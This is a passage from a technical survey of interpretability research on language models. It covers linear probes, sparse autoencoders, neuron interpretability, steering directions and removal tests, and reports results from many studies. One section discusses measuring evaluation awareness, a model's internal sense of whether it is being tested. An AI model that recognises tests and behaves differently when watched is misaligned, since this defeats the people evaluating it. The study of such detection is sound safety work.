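| Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 0.966 / 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
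| Negative review | Negation words | 0.992 / 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Changing what a restaurant review said about the food could move its "service" score most of the way to the opposite verdict. Among the more accurate probes, AUROC didn't indicate which ones had this problem. Its rank correlation with the shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

The last two rows help to identify the cause. First-person words were a bigger problem for the probes than negation words, even though negation words are about twice as common in negative product reviews as in positive ones, while first-person words are equally common in both. The artificial 90% agreement in the training data therefore mattered more than the natural association. When Klein trained the probes on balanced data, the net shift mostly disappeared in three of the settings. Some of it remained for food and service, whose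 directions in the model lie close together (cosines of 0.65 to 0.83).

Klein reduced probes' sensitivity to nuisance features by selecting the probe that did best on development examples where target and nuisance disagree, and by adding candidate probes that first remove the nuisance direction from the activation. For Qwen, this cut the gender shift from 0.22 to 0.03 and the food shift from 0.69 to 0.34. Average AUROC fell by less than 0.01 in every setting. The method works only for nuisances that someone has identified and labelled.

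The edits are the weak point of the study. A language model wrote most of them, and two language models judged whether anything else had changed. The judges accepted only 41% of the food edits, which left 86 pairs. But one of Klein's most worrying results does not depend on edits. Klein trained toxicity probes on data in which toxic comments usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate of these probes tended to rank harmless comments about those groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

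### Directions that depend on the prompt

Researchers usually compute mean-difference directions from pairs of prompts they wrote. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the prompts' wording matters when measuring evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of whether it is being tested. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, one with scores rising with model size and the other with scores falling.

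Noël wrote six wordings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and used all 36 pairs with identical task text. Each pair gave one direction per layer. As in the earlier studies, the score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the score's correlation with the logarithm of model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the "ordinary use" wording could move the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

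The slopes weren't random, even though a correlation of either sign can easily arise by chance with only four models. When Noël split the test items in half, each wording gave similar slopes on both halves, and both signs also appeared in two other model families. The wordings also produced different directions. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

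Adding test items hardly improves comparisons between models, because different wordings rank the models differently. Noël estimates that the common design, with one wording, has a reliability of 0.018, where 0.80 is the usual standard. Unlimited test items would raise this to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.541. But if the true differences between models are as large as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough.

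The test set is also flawed, because its "testing" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its "deployment" items are real user requests. A classifier can therefore separate them with an AUROC of 0.993 using only which words occur. Noël also adapted the control task to directions of this kind by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the test. The resulting directions carry no information about evaluation, but they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the best of many layers can score well by chance.

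The results undermine the practice of treating the score from one wording as a property of the model. They don't show that models can't tell when someone is testing them. One of the two published trends, from a study of 15 models, remained after the only correction Noël could apply to it.

### Predicting activations from concepts

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how much of an activation a concept accounts for. In wav2vec2, a speech model, a linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty and their scores have no common scale, so the higher accuracy for speakers doesn't show that the model mostly represents speakers.

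In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predict activations from properties of the input, rather than the reverse. Their encoding probe is a linear regression on known properties such as the speaker, the speech sound, the word and its place in the sentence. They measure error as unexplained variance, the fraction of the activation's variance that the prediction misses. They then refit the regression without one group of properties. The increase in unexplained variance is that group's contribution beyond what the other properties explain.

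By this measure, speech sounds and acoustics each contributed more than speaker identity at every layer of wav2vec2, although speakers were easier to decode. But in the top layers of a version trained further to identify speakers, removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained, while removing speech sounds had little effect. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers with above-chance accuracy.

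The same method can separate correlated concepts. An ordinary probe has trouble distinguishing grammar from word identity, which is the problem that motivated control tasks. In both BERT, a text model, and wav2vec2, removing grammatical properties from the regression increased the unexplained variance even when information about the words remained. So the models encode some grammar beyond word identity, at least as a standard set of word vectors represents word identity. Shen and colleagues warn that a property's measured contribution depends on which properties the regression includes and how richly it describes them, so comparisons between groups of properties are rough.

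The encoding probe measures use no better than the decoding probe does. In the toy layer, where $y = 3h_1 + 0h_2 + 5h_3$, suppose the first coordinate shrinks to $h_1 = 0.01c$ while $h_2$ stays equal to $c$. The concept explains all the variance in the layer, but 99.99% of that variance lies in $h_2$, which has no effect on the output. The concept affects the output only through $h_1$, which accounts for the other 0.01%.

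### Sparse autoencoders

Both kinds of probe require the researcher to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a small network that compresses each activation into a short list of active features and then rebuilds it:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + a_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation level of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction, of length one. The vectors $e_i$ and the offsets $a_i$ decide when the feature switches on. Training adjusts all of these on many millions of activations to minimise

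$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to exactly zero on any given input. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the few features with the highest values. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions. One for Llama-3-8B has 65,536 features, sixteen for each dimension of the residual stream.

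Researchers hope that a typical activation combines a few concepts out of a very large number, so that the sparse description with the lowest loss will use one feature per concept. The loss doesn't guarantee this, and it doesn't include the original model's output. In the toy layer, with $h_1 = h_2 = c$, a single feature with direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct every activation. Half of its squared length lies along the inert $h_2$. No feature will point along $h_3$, which has the greatest sensitivity, because $h_3$ doesn't vary.

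A trained dictionary is a numbered list of directions, or features, without names. To name a feature, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. In an example from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, GPT-4o-mini used tokens and activation levels to describe feature 24,829 of the Llama dictionary as references to people called Jablonski, and similar names, in connection with the CIA.

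A feature's name is a hypothesis about which inputs activate it. Researchers can test the name by having another language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Even perfect predictions would not show how the feature affects the output. A name based on the feature's strongest activations can also fail to describe its ordinary ones, which may make up most of its activity.

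Barez and colleagues list further problems with the dictionaries. Some features never activate, and others are near-duplicates. A general feature can also miss cases it should cover. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate "snake" feature already covers that word. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points can also contain different features. This last problem is the most serious for claims that a model "has" a certain feature, because those claims depend partly on which dictionary is used.

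### The dispute over single neurons

Dictionaries became popular because the network's own units seemed unreadable. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which computes thousands of numbers from the residual stream. Each number is computed by a unit called a neuron, which multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back to the stream. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from the entries of the residual stream.

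*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) rejected neurons as units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons, so a dictionary is needed to separate them.

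In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition, now attributes the mistake to flaws in early image models and to weak tools. Each neuron has two "poles", one for each sign of its activation, and preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main function. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 90% figure is rough because, as Cammarata admits, it depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

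*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more careful measurements from another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks, selected separately for each input, raised the language-modelling loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given a short description of a neuron could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

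Part of the dispute is over what it means for a neuron to have a single function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpret each neuron by the vector it adds to the residual stream, which they translate into words with the J-lens. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B pushes the model towards "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has a single function if judged by its output, and the automated description of its inputs doesn't mention that function. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

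Part of the disagreement comes from using "polysemantic" both for what a neuron responds to and for what it writes. A neuron that responds to many unrelated inputs can still write one consistent thing. Evidence that it does so doesn't refute the older observation about its inputs, but it does weaken the argument that this observation shows a dictionary is needed.

Other objections are about the evidence. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) finds that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept respond to other concepts, usually at different levels of activation. This is compatible with Goodfire's results if one looks only at strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find most of a neuron's influence. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that such findings depend on the prompts studied, whereas safety researchers care about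 behaviour in unusual situations.

The sparsity result also looks less impressive when models of different sizes are compared. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times higher in the largest because it has far more neurons. A person trying to follow the computation has to read all of those neurons, whatever share of the total they are.

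Neurons have a practical advantage for simply detecting a concept because they need no labels or extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to find harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

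## Why the best direction for detecting a concept is seldom the best for steering it

Researchers often take the direction from a probe that detects a concept well and reuse it for steering, but detection and steering have different requirements. A detector has to separate two sets of activations, which is easiest along directions where neither set varies much. Steering has to change something the later layers respond to, and that may lie along a direction where activations vary a lot.

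### A layer with two coordinates

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the mean difference for a concept is $\Delta\mu = (2, 0.5)$. Within each class, the activations are normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma = \text{diag}(4, 0.04)$, so the coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. The concept shifts the first coordinate by one standard deviation, so the classes overlap heavily there. The shift in the second coordinate is smaller, but it equals 2.5 standard deviations.

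Ronald Fisher's classical criterion for a detector, which *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023) reconstructs, is the squared difference between the averages divided by the variance, both measured along the chosen direction. The direction that maximises it is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = (0.5,\ 12.5)$$

The second coordinate gets 25 times the weight of the first because it varies much less, even though its shift is only a quarter as large. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than this weighted sum.

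Let $g$ be the gradient of a linear output. Moving one unit along $v$ then changes the output by $g \cdot v$.

| Direction (length one) | AUROC | Output change, g = (1, 0) | Output change, g = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, (0.04, 0.999) | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| Mean difference, (0.97, 0.24) | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

If the later layers depend only on the first coordinate, the Fisher direction is almost useless for steering, even though it is the better detector. If they depend only on the second, it is better at steering too. The activations are the same in both cases, so $\Delta\mu$ and $\Sigma$ cannot determine which direction steers better. That depends on $g$, a property of the later layers. The most effective push of a given length is along $g$.

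The mean difference is still a reasonable choice when $g$ is unknown. When the concept appears, the average activation moves only along that direction, so the use $u_v$ along it equals the whole average output difference, $g \cdot \Delta\mu$. Adding the full vector $\Delta\mu$ to an activation therefore changes a linear output by as much as the concept does on average, which is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A push of the same length along the Fisher direction changes it by 0.08 and 2.06, respectively. However, the change of 2.06 requires moving the second coordinate about ten standard deviations, and in a real network the gradient may be quite different that far out.

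Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, analyse an ideal case in which the concept shifts every activation by the same vector. In this case, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly. A trained classifier may find roughly the right direction but give a vector that is much too short, and the direction of greatest variance in the activations may be unrelated to the concept. But the assumption of a constant shift favours the mean difference.

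### A decoder's weights and the pattern a signal leaves

The same geometry misled brain researchers who trained classifiers on recordings and then read the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the mistake with two sensors. The first records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second records only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The best decoder computes $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ perfectly. Its weights, $(1, -1)$, are equally large, although the second sensor picks up none of the signal.

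In their next example, the channel that looks useless even gets the larger weight. The two class averages differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the second channel helps cancel noise in the first. The Fisher weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$, and using them raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92.

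Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter and the trace that the signal leaves in the channels a pattern. For a single decoded signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w$$

Multiplying the Fisher direction by the covariance undoes the division by the covariance and returns $\Delta\mu$. A filter can have the same shape as the pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated, which they say is hardly ever true of real brain data. They imagine a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut, and who removes the wrong tissue and leaves the tissue that should have been removed.

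This lets us interpret the mean difference as the pattern a concept produces in a layer, and explains why a probe's weights generally differ from it. But the pattern describes only how the layer encodes the concept, so in the two-coordinate example it is $(2, 0.5)$ whichever coordinate the later layers read.

### Quiet directions that hold only noise

The quiet coordinate in the example really does carry the concept. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a probe can also put large weights on quiet directions that have nothing to do with it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out how this happens in linear regression. If one describes the activations by their principal directions, along which they are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each direction $v$ is

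$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\text{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the projection onto $v$ and the target $f$ in a sample of $n$ examples, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$. Ridge regularisation penalises large weights with strength $\lambda$, and ordinary regression has $\lambda = 0$.

A direction unrelated to the target still has some covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_v \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$ over $n$ examples, where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the direction and the target. Dividing by the direction's variance gives a weight of about $\sigma_f / (\sigma_v \sqrt{n})$, which grows as $\sigma_v$ shrinks. With 8,000 examples and $\sigma_f = 1$, an irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with a standard deviation of 0.001 gets about 11. The penalty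 prevents such large weights by keeping the divisor above $\lambda/n$.

Emneby and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They took the activation for one person, replaced its component along a direction with the value from another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's. The ordinary probe had the lowest decoding error (0.07, where always guessing the average year scores 1), but swapping along its direction left the decade error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The best ridge probe had a higher decoding error, 0.25, but swapping along its direction cut the decade error to 7.1. A direction trained directly on the results of such swaps lowered that error to 6.4.

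The comparison overstates how well the ordinary probe decodes, since the researchers scored it on its own training examples. They also chose the ridge strength that made the swaps work best, so the result doesn't mean that tuning a probe for accuracy would find an equally good direction. A swap moves the activation only as far as the activations for two people naturally differ. That distance is tiny along a direction where activations vary very little, so the ordinary probe could fail this test even if the output were fairly sensitive to its direction.

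In a toy transformer, the same problem appeared even though the data included every possible input sequence up to length eight and so had no sampling noise. Small covariances between quiet directions and the target remained, and the ordinary probe magnified them too. Emneby and colleagues do not identify the cause of these covariances. The ordinary probe's directions were almost perpendicular (89.8°) to the directions trained on interventions, while the best ridge probe's directions were 28.9° from them.

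As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the direction of the probe's weights approaches that of the covariances between the activations and the target. For a binary target, these covariances are proportional to the difference in mean activations, so increasing the penalty gradually turns the probe's direction into that of the usual steering vector.

### The causal inner product

The theorem mentioned earlier, which relates measuring and steering directions in the last layer, comes from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$, where $h$ is the last-layer activation and $u$ is a word's row of the unembedding matrix. If $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$ and the differences for all similar pairs point in the same direction $p$, then the projection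 of $h$ onto $p$ measures how strongly the model favours female words over male ones.

A good steering direction $s$ should change its target concept without changing other concepts that can vary independently of it. This requires $s \cdot p > 0$ and $s \cdot q = 0$, where $p$ is the measuring direction of the target concept and $q$ is that of any such other concept. Park and colleagues call such pairs of concepts causally separable. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

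Suppose $p = (1, 0)$ for gender and $q = (1, 1)$ for language. Steering along $p$ changes the language score as much as the gender score. Steering along $s = (1, -1)$ changes only gender. An inner product $p^\top M q$ is causal if it makes the measuring directions of separable concepts perpendicular. Once one has the matrix $M$, the steering direction is

$$s = M p$$

For the two concepts here, a suitable $M$ has rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, which gives $s = (1, -1)$ as required. For a real model, Park and colleagues estimate $M$ as the inverse covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Their formula uses this covariance to turn a detector into a shift, while Fisher's similar formula uses the covariance of activations to turn a shift into a detector.

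The proofs need several assumptions. Each concept must have two values, and the output word must determine which one applies. There must be as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, and their measuring directions must span the space. The values of two separable concepts must be uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. These assumptions still leave one free number per dimension in the choice of $M$. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to 1.

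The theory also excludes most probes in use. A trained probe can pick up correlated concepts, while a direction built from word pairs does not. For example, Klein's probes for service also picked up sentiment about food.

Within those limits, the experiments succeeded. In LLaMA-2-7B, word pairs shared a common direction for 26 of 27 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After the prompt "Long live the", adding larger multiples of the computed gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. Adding the direction raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change that of "King" relative to "king", so it did not affect capitalisation.

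The near-perpendicular angles between concepts are weaker support, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum critique, reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where the theory predicts it shouldn't. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the underlying ideal as a setting in which steering can be "lossless and safe". But a model with more separable concepts than dimensions can't meet this ideal for all of them, because a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions under any inner product.

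### Comparing directions at the same side effect

The theorem doesn't cover the middle layers, so the question there is empirical. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues considered both a probe's weights and the mean difference as directions for making a model more truthful. They found that the mean difference could steer better than the probe's weights, as did Marks and Tegmark in separate work. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reflected activations across the plane perpendicular to each probe's weights and found that the mean difference affected the output most, although the effects in the middle layers were fairly small.

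*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that classes were clearly separated along the mean difference in datasets where steering worked well, and overlapped in datasets where it worked badly. Separation along the Fisher direction differed little between the two groups, so knowing that a Fisher probe could detect the concept didn't help predict whether steering would work.

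These studies compare a few fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured what happens in between, using a family of directions controlled by one number:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance and $I$ the identity matrix, so $\lambda$ is added to the variance along every direction. When $\lambda$ is small, the Fisher direction fully accounts for differences in variance. As *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes, the added term makes the variances more even, which brings the Fisher direction closer to the mean difference. The two are nearly the same when $\lambda$ is very large. In the two-coordinate example, $\lambda = 1$ gives the direction (0.64, 0.77), with an AUROC of 0.82 and an output change of 0.64 for $g = (1,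 0)$.

Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, because activations in the three models they tested have very different scales. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse and the extreme low end of the family isn't a true Fisher direction. They did not test ordinary trained probes, though the ideal direction for logistic regression is the same as the Fisher direction when the classes are normally distributed with equal covariance.

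Pushing harder along any direction makes it look better at steering, so the strength of each push was adjusted until every direction had the same small side effect. The side effect was measured as the average KL divergence in next-word probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, which for small pushes grows with the square of the strength. The best direction under this limit is $F^{-1}g$, where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly pushes in each direction disturb neutral text. The Fisher direction also uses an inverse matrix, but that matrix depends on how activations vary, while $F$ depends on what the later layers do with a push.

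The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer just under halfway through the network. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the difference between the log-probability of a true answer and that of the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best at or near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference itself. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. Gemma's mean differences barely detected either concept (AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63) but still worked for steering.

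Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. For each curve, they defined the best range as the best direction plus any others within one standard error of it. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best range for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best range for probing did, although the two ranges overlapped in four of those. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where steering with the mean difference had no effect.

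The point where steering works best is much less stable. In the main experiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. A second experiment used matching texts for the probe and the steering prompt. In the table, 1 means the same steering effect as the mean difference, and the best direction was chosen on separate data.

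| Concept | Model | λ = τ, main | λ = τ, matched | Best direction, main | Best direction, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

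For sentiment, an intermediate direction at first beat the mean difference by 27 to 56%. When the researchers used matched texts, this gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, the gain instead increased, mainly because the mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Even in that case, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. These results are good evidence that the best directions for steering and probing differ, but poor evidence that the mean difference is always the better steering vector.

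A geometric model accounts for most of the main results. It assumes that a push affects the behaviour only through its component along the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, so a direction's effect is its allowed strength times its cosine with $\Delta\mu$. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. Near the best probe for truthfulness, the cosine was low and the budget allowed only slightly harder pushes, which explains the weak steering in LLaMA and Qwen. The model predicted too little steering in Gemma, whose mean difference has a large component that contributes to neither detection nor steering.

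The study has other gaps. The truthfulness directions come from the same benchmark used to test them, although from different questions. A larger margin for the true answer doesn't necessarily change which answer the model gives. A push that is mild on neutral sentences may still disrupt the model's performance on the task.

For a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer, the split between the best directions for detecting and steering was smaller. The best probe steered 73 to 100% as strongly as the mean difference. Steering towards "unknown" along the mean difference made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers varied between samples, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they kept repeating the same wrong answer.

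### Carrying directions from one model to another

Steering vectors and probes also require different formulas when transferred between models. Let the matrix $M_{AB}$ map activations of model A to those of model B, and let $M_{BA}$ be a separately fitted map back. A steering vector $\delta$ is a change in A's activations, so in B it becomes $M_{AB}\,\delta$. A probe $w$ scores an activation of A by taking its dot product with $w$. To score an activation $h$ of B, one first maps it back to A, which gives $w \cdot (M_{BA} h) = (M_{BA}^\top w) \cdot h$. The probe for B is therefore $M_{BA}^\top w$.

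Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text for every ordered pair of their three models. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

The percentages measure different things, and AUROC makes losses near its ceiling look small. When the researchers converted AUROC to the distance between the classes in standard deviations, the probes kept 65 to 79% and still led in 9 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, so poor fit may explain some of the lost steering. The 12 cases come from only three models, so they are far from independent.

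The evidence that steering vectors and probes need separate rules for moving them between models is clearer. Gemma's mean differences had 62 to 81% of the effect of the other two models' own mean differences when moved to those models by the rule for steering vectors, but practically no effect when moved by the rule for probes.

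## Concepts that can be read but do not drive the output

If shifting a model's activations along a probe's direction doesn't change the output, the model may not use the concept, or the probe may have found a poor direction for steering. Removing the concept is a better test, because if the model relies on it, deleting all the information about it that a probe can detect should damage the output.

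### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this idea to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict a word. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, removed its directions from every activation, and repeated this with new classifiers until one did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They repeated the removal because a new classifier can usually find the same property along another direction. They then had BERT predict words from the altered final-layer activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

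| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, intact | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

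Probes could read phrase boundaries well (guessing gives about 59%), but removing them did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing grammatical relations did, but this is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because deleting 738 of its 768 dimensions at random was almost as destructive. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy and the damage from removal had a rank correlation of about 0.09, though six data points are too few to establish much.

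A second version masked the word BERT had to predict. Removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Where BERT had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". It apparently used part of speech largely to identify where a function word belonged.

### What a fair removal requires

A removal test can mislead in two ways. The removal may be incomplete, leaving some of the concept behind, or it may be unselective, taking other things with it. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, described earlier, is a different measure.)

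A concept can look unused if it is only partly removed. In the toy layer $y = 3h_1 + 0h_2 + 5h_3$, where $h_1 = h_2 = c$, deleting $h_2$ leaves the output unchanged, but $c$ still affects the output through $h_1$.

Unselective removal can make an unused concept look important. Suppose a model doesn't use the coordinate that holds $c$, and its output depends on another coordinate, which holds a concept $n$ that agrees with $c$ on 90% of inputs. The first round of amnesic probing deletes $c$. The next classifier can still predict $c$ from $n$ with 90% accuracy, so the procedure deletes $n$ too. This changes the output, so the model appears to use $c$. As long as the two concepts are correlated, removing all information about $c$ from this layer also removes information about $n$.

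Elazar and colleagues tested whether deleting a property from BERT's representations had also destroyed other information. They gave the model the deleted labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so that deletion had removed more than the labels. Full recovery is only limited evidence that nothing else was lost, because a retrained layer can learn to use labels that the original layer ignored.

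Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, directly measured whether an intervention changes the property it targets and leaves another alone. They gave BERT sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. The intervention was meant to change the encoded number (singular or plural) of "boy" but not that of "keys". Separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two numbers were independent, then read both from the altered activation.

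After a perfect removal, the probe for "boy" should be undecided. If it gives "singular" a probability $p$, completeness is

$$1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the probe is certain. Some interventions try to turn singular into plural instead of erasing number, and their completeness is the probability that the probe gives to "plural". Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probabilities for "keys", as a share of the largest possible change. The table shows each method in the final layer at the strength that best balanced the two.

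| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Removal by a different method (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Flipping the value with linear classifiers (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Flipping the value with nonlinear probes | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |

A completeness of 0.33 corresponds to a validation probe that still assigns about 83% probability to one answer. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as repeated removal, but it pushes each activation to the opposite side of their decision boundaries instead of deleting the component they use. At most of the strengths tested, this sharply reduced the accuracy of BERT's verb choices, which had been 98.6%.

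Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure is the problem, because no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. An erased activation is therefore unlike anything the validation probe was trained on, and the probe may be misreading it. Either way, finding no effect after erasing a property is weaker evidence than finding no effect after reversing it, and the phrase-boundary result comes from erasure. The measurements cover one model and two properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and reports an intervention with perfect completeness.

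### A truth probe split into features

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, much of what the probe reads may have no effect on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. The prompts told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Ablating the whole probe direction at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the answers.

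To find out which parts of the direction mattered, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. If $w$ is the probe direction, and feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation level $f_i$, the probe's score is roughly

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

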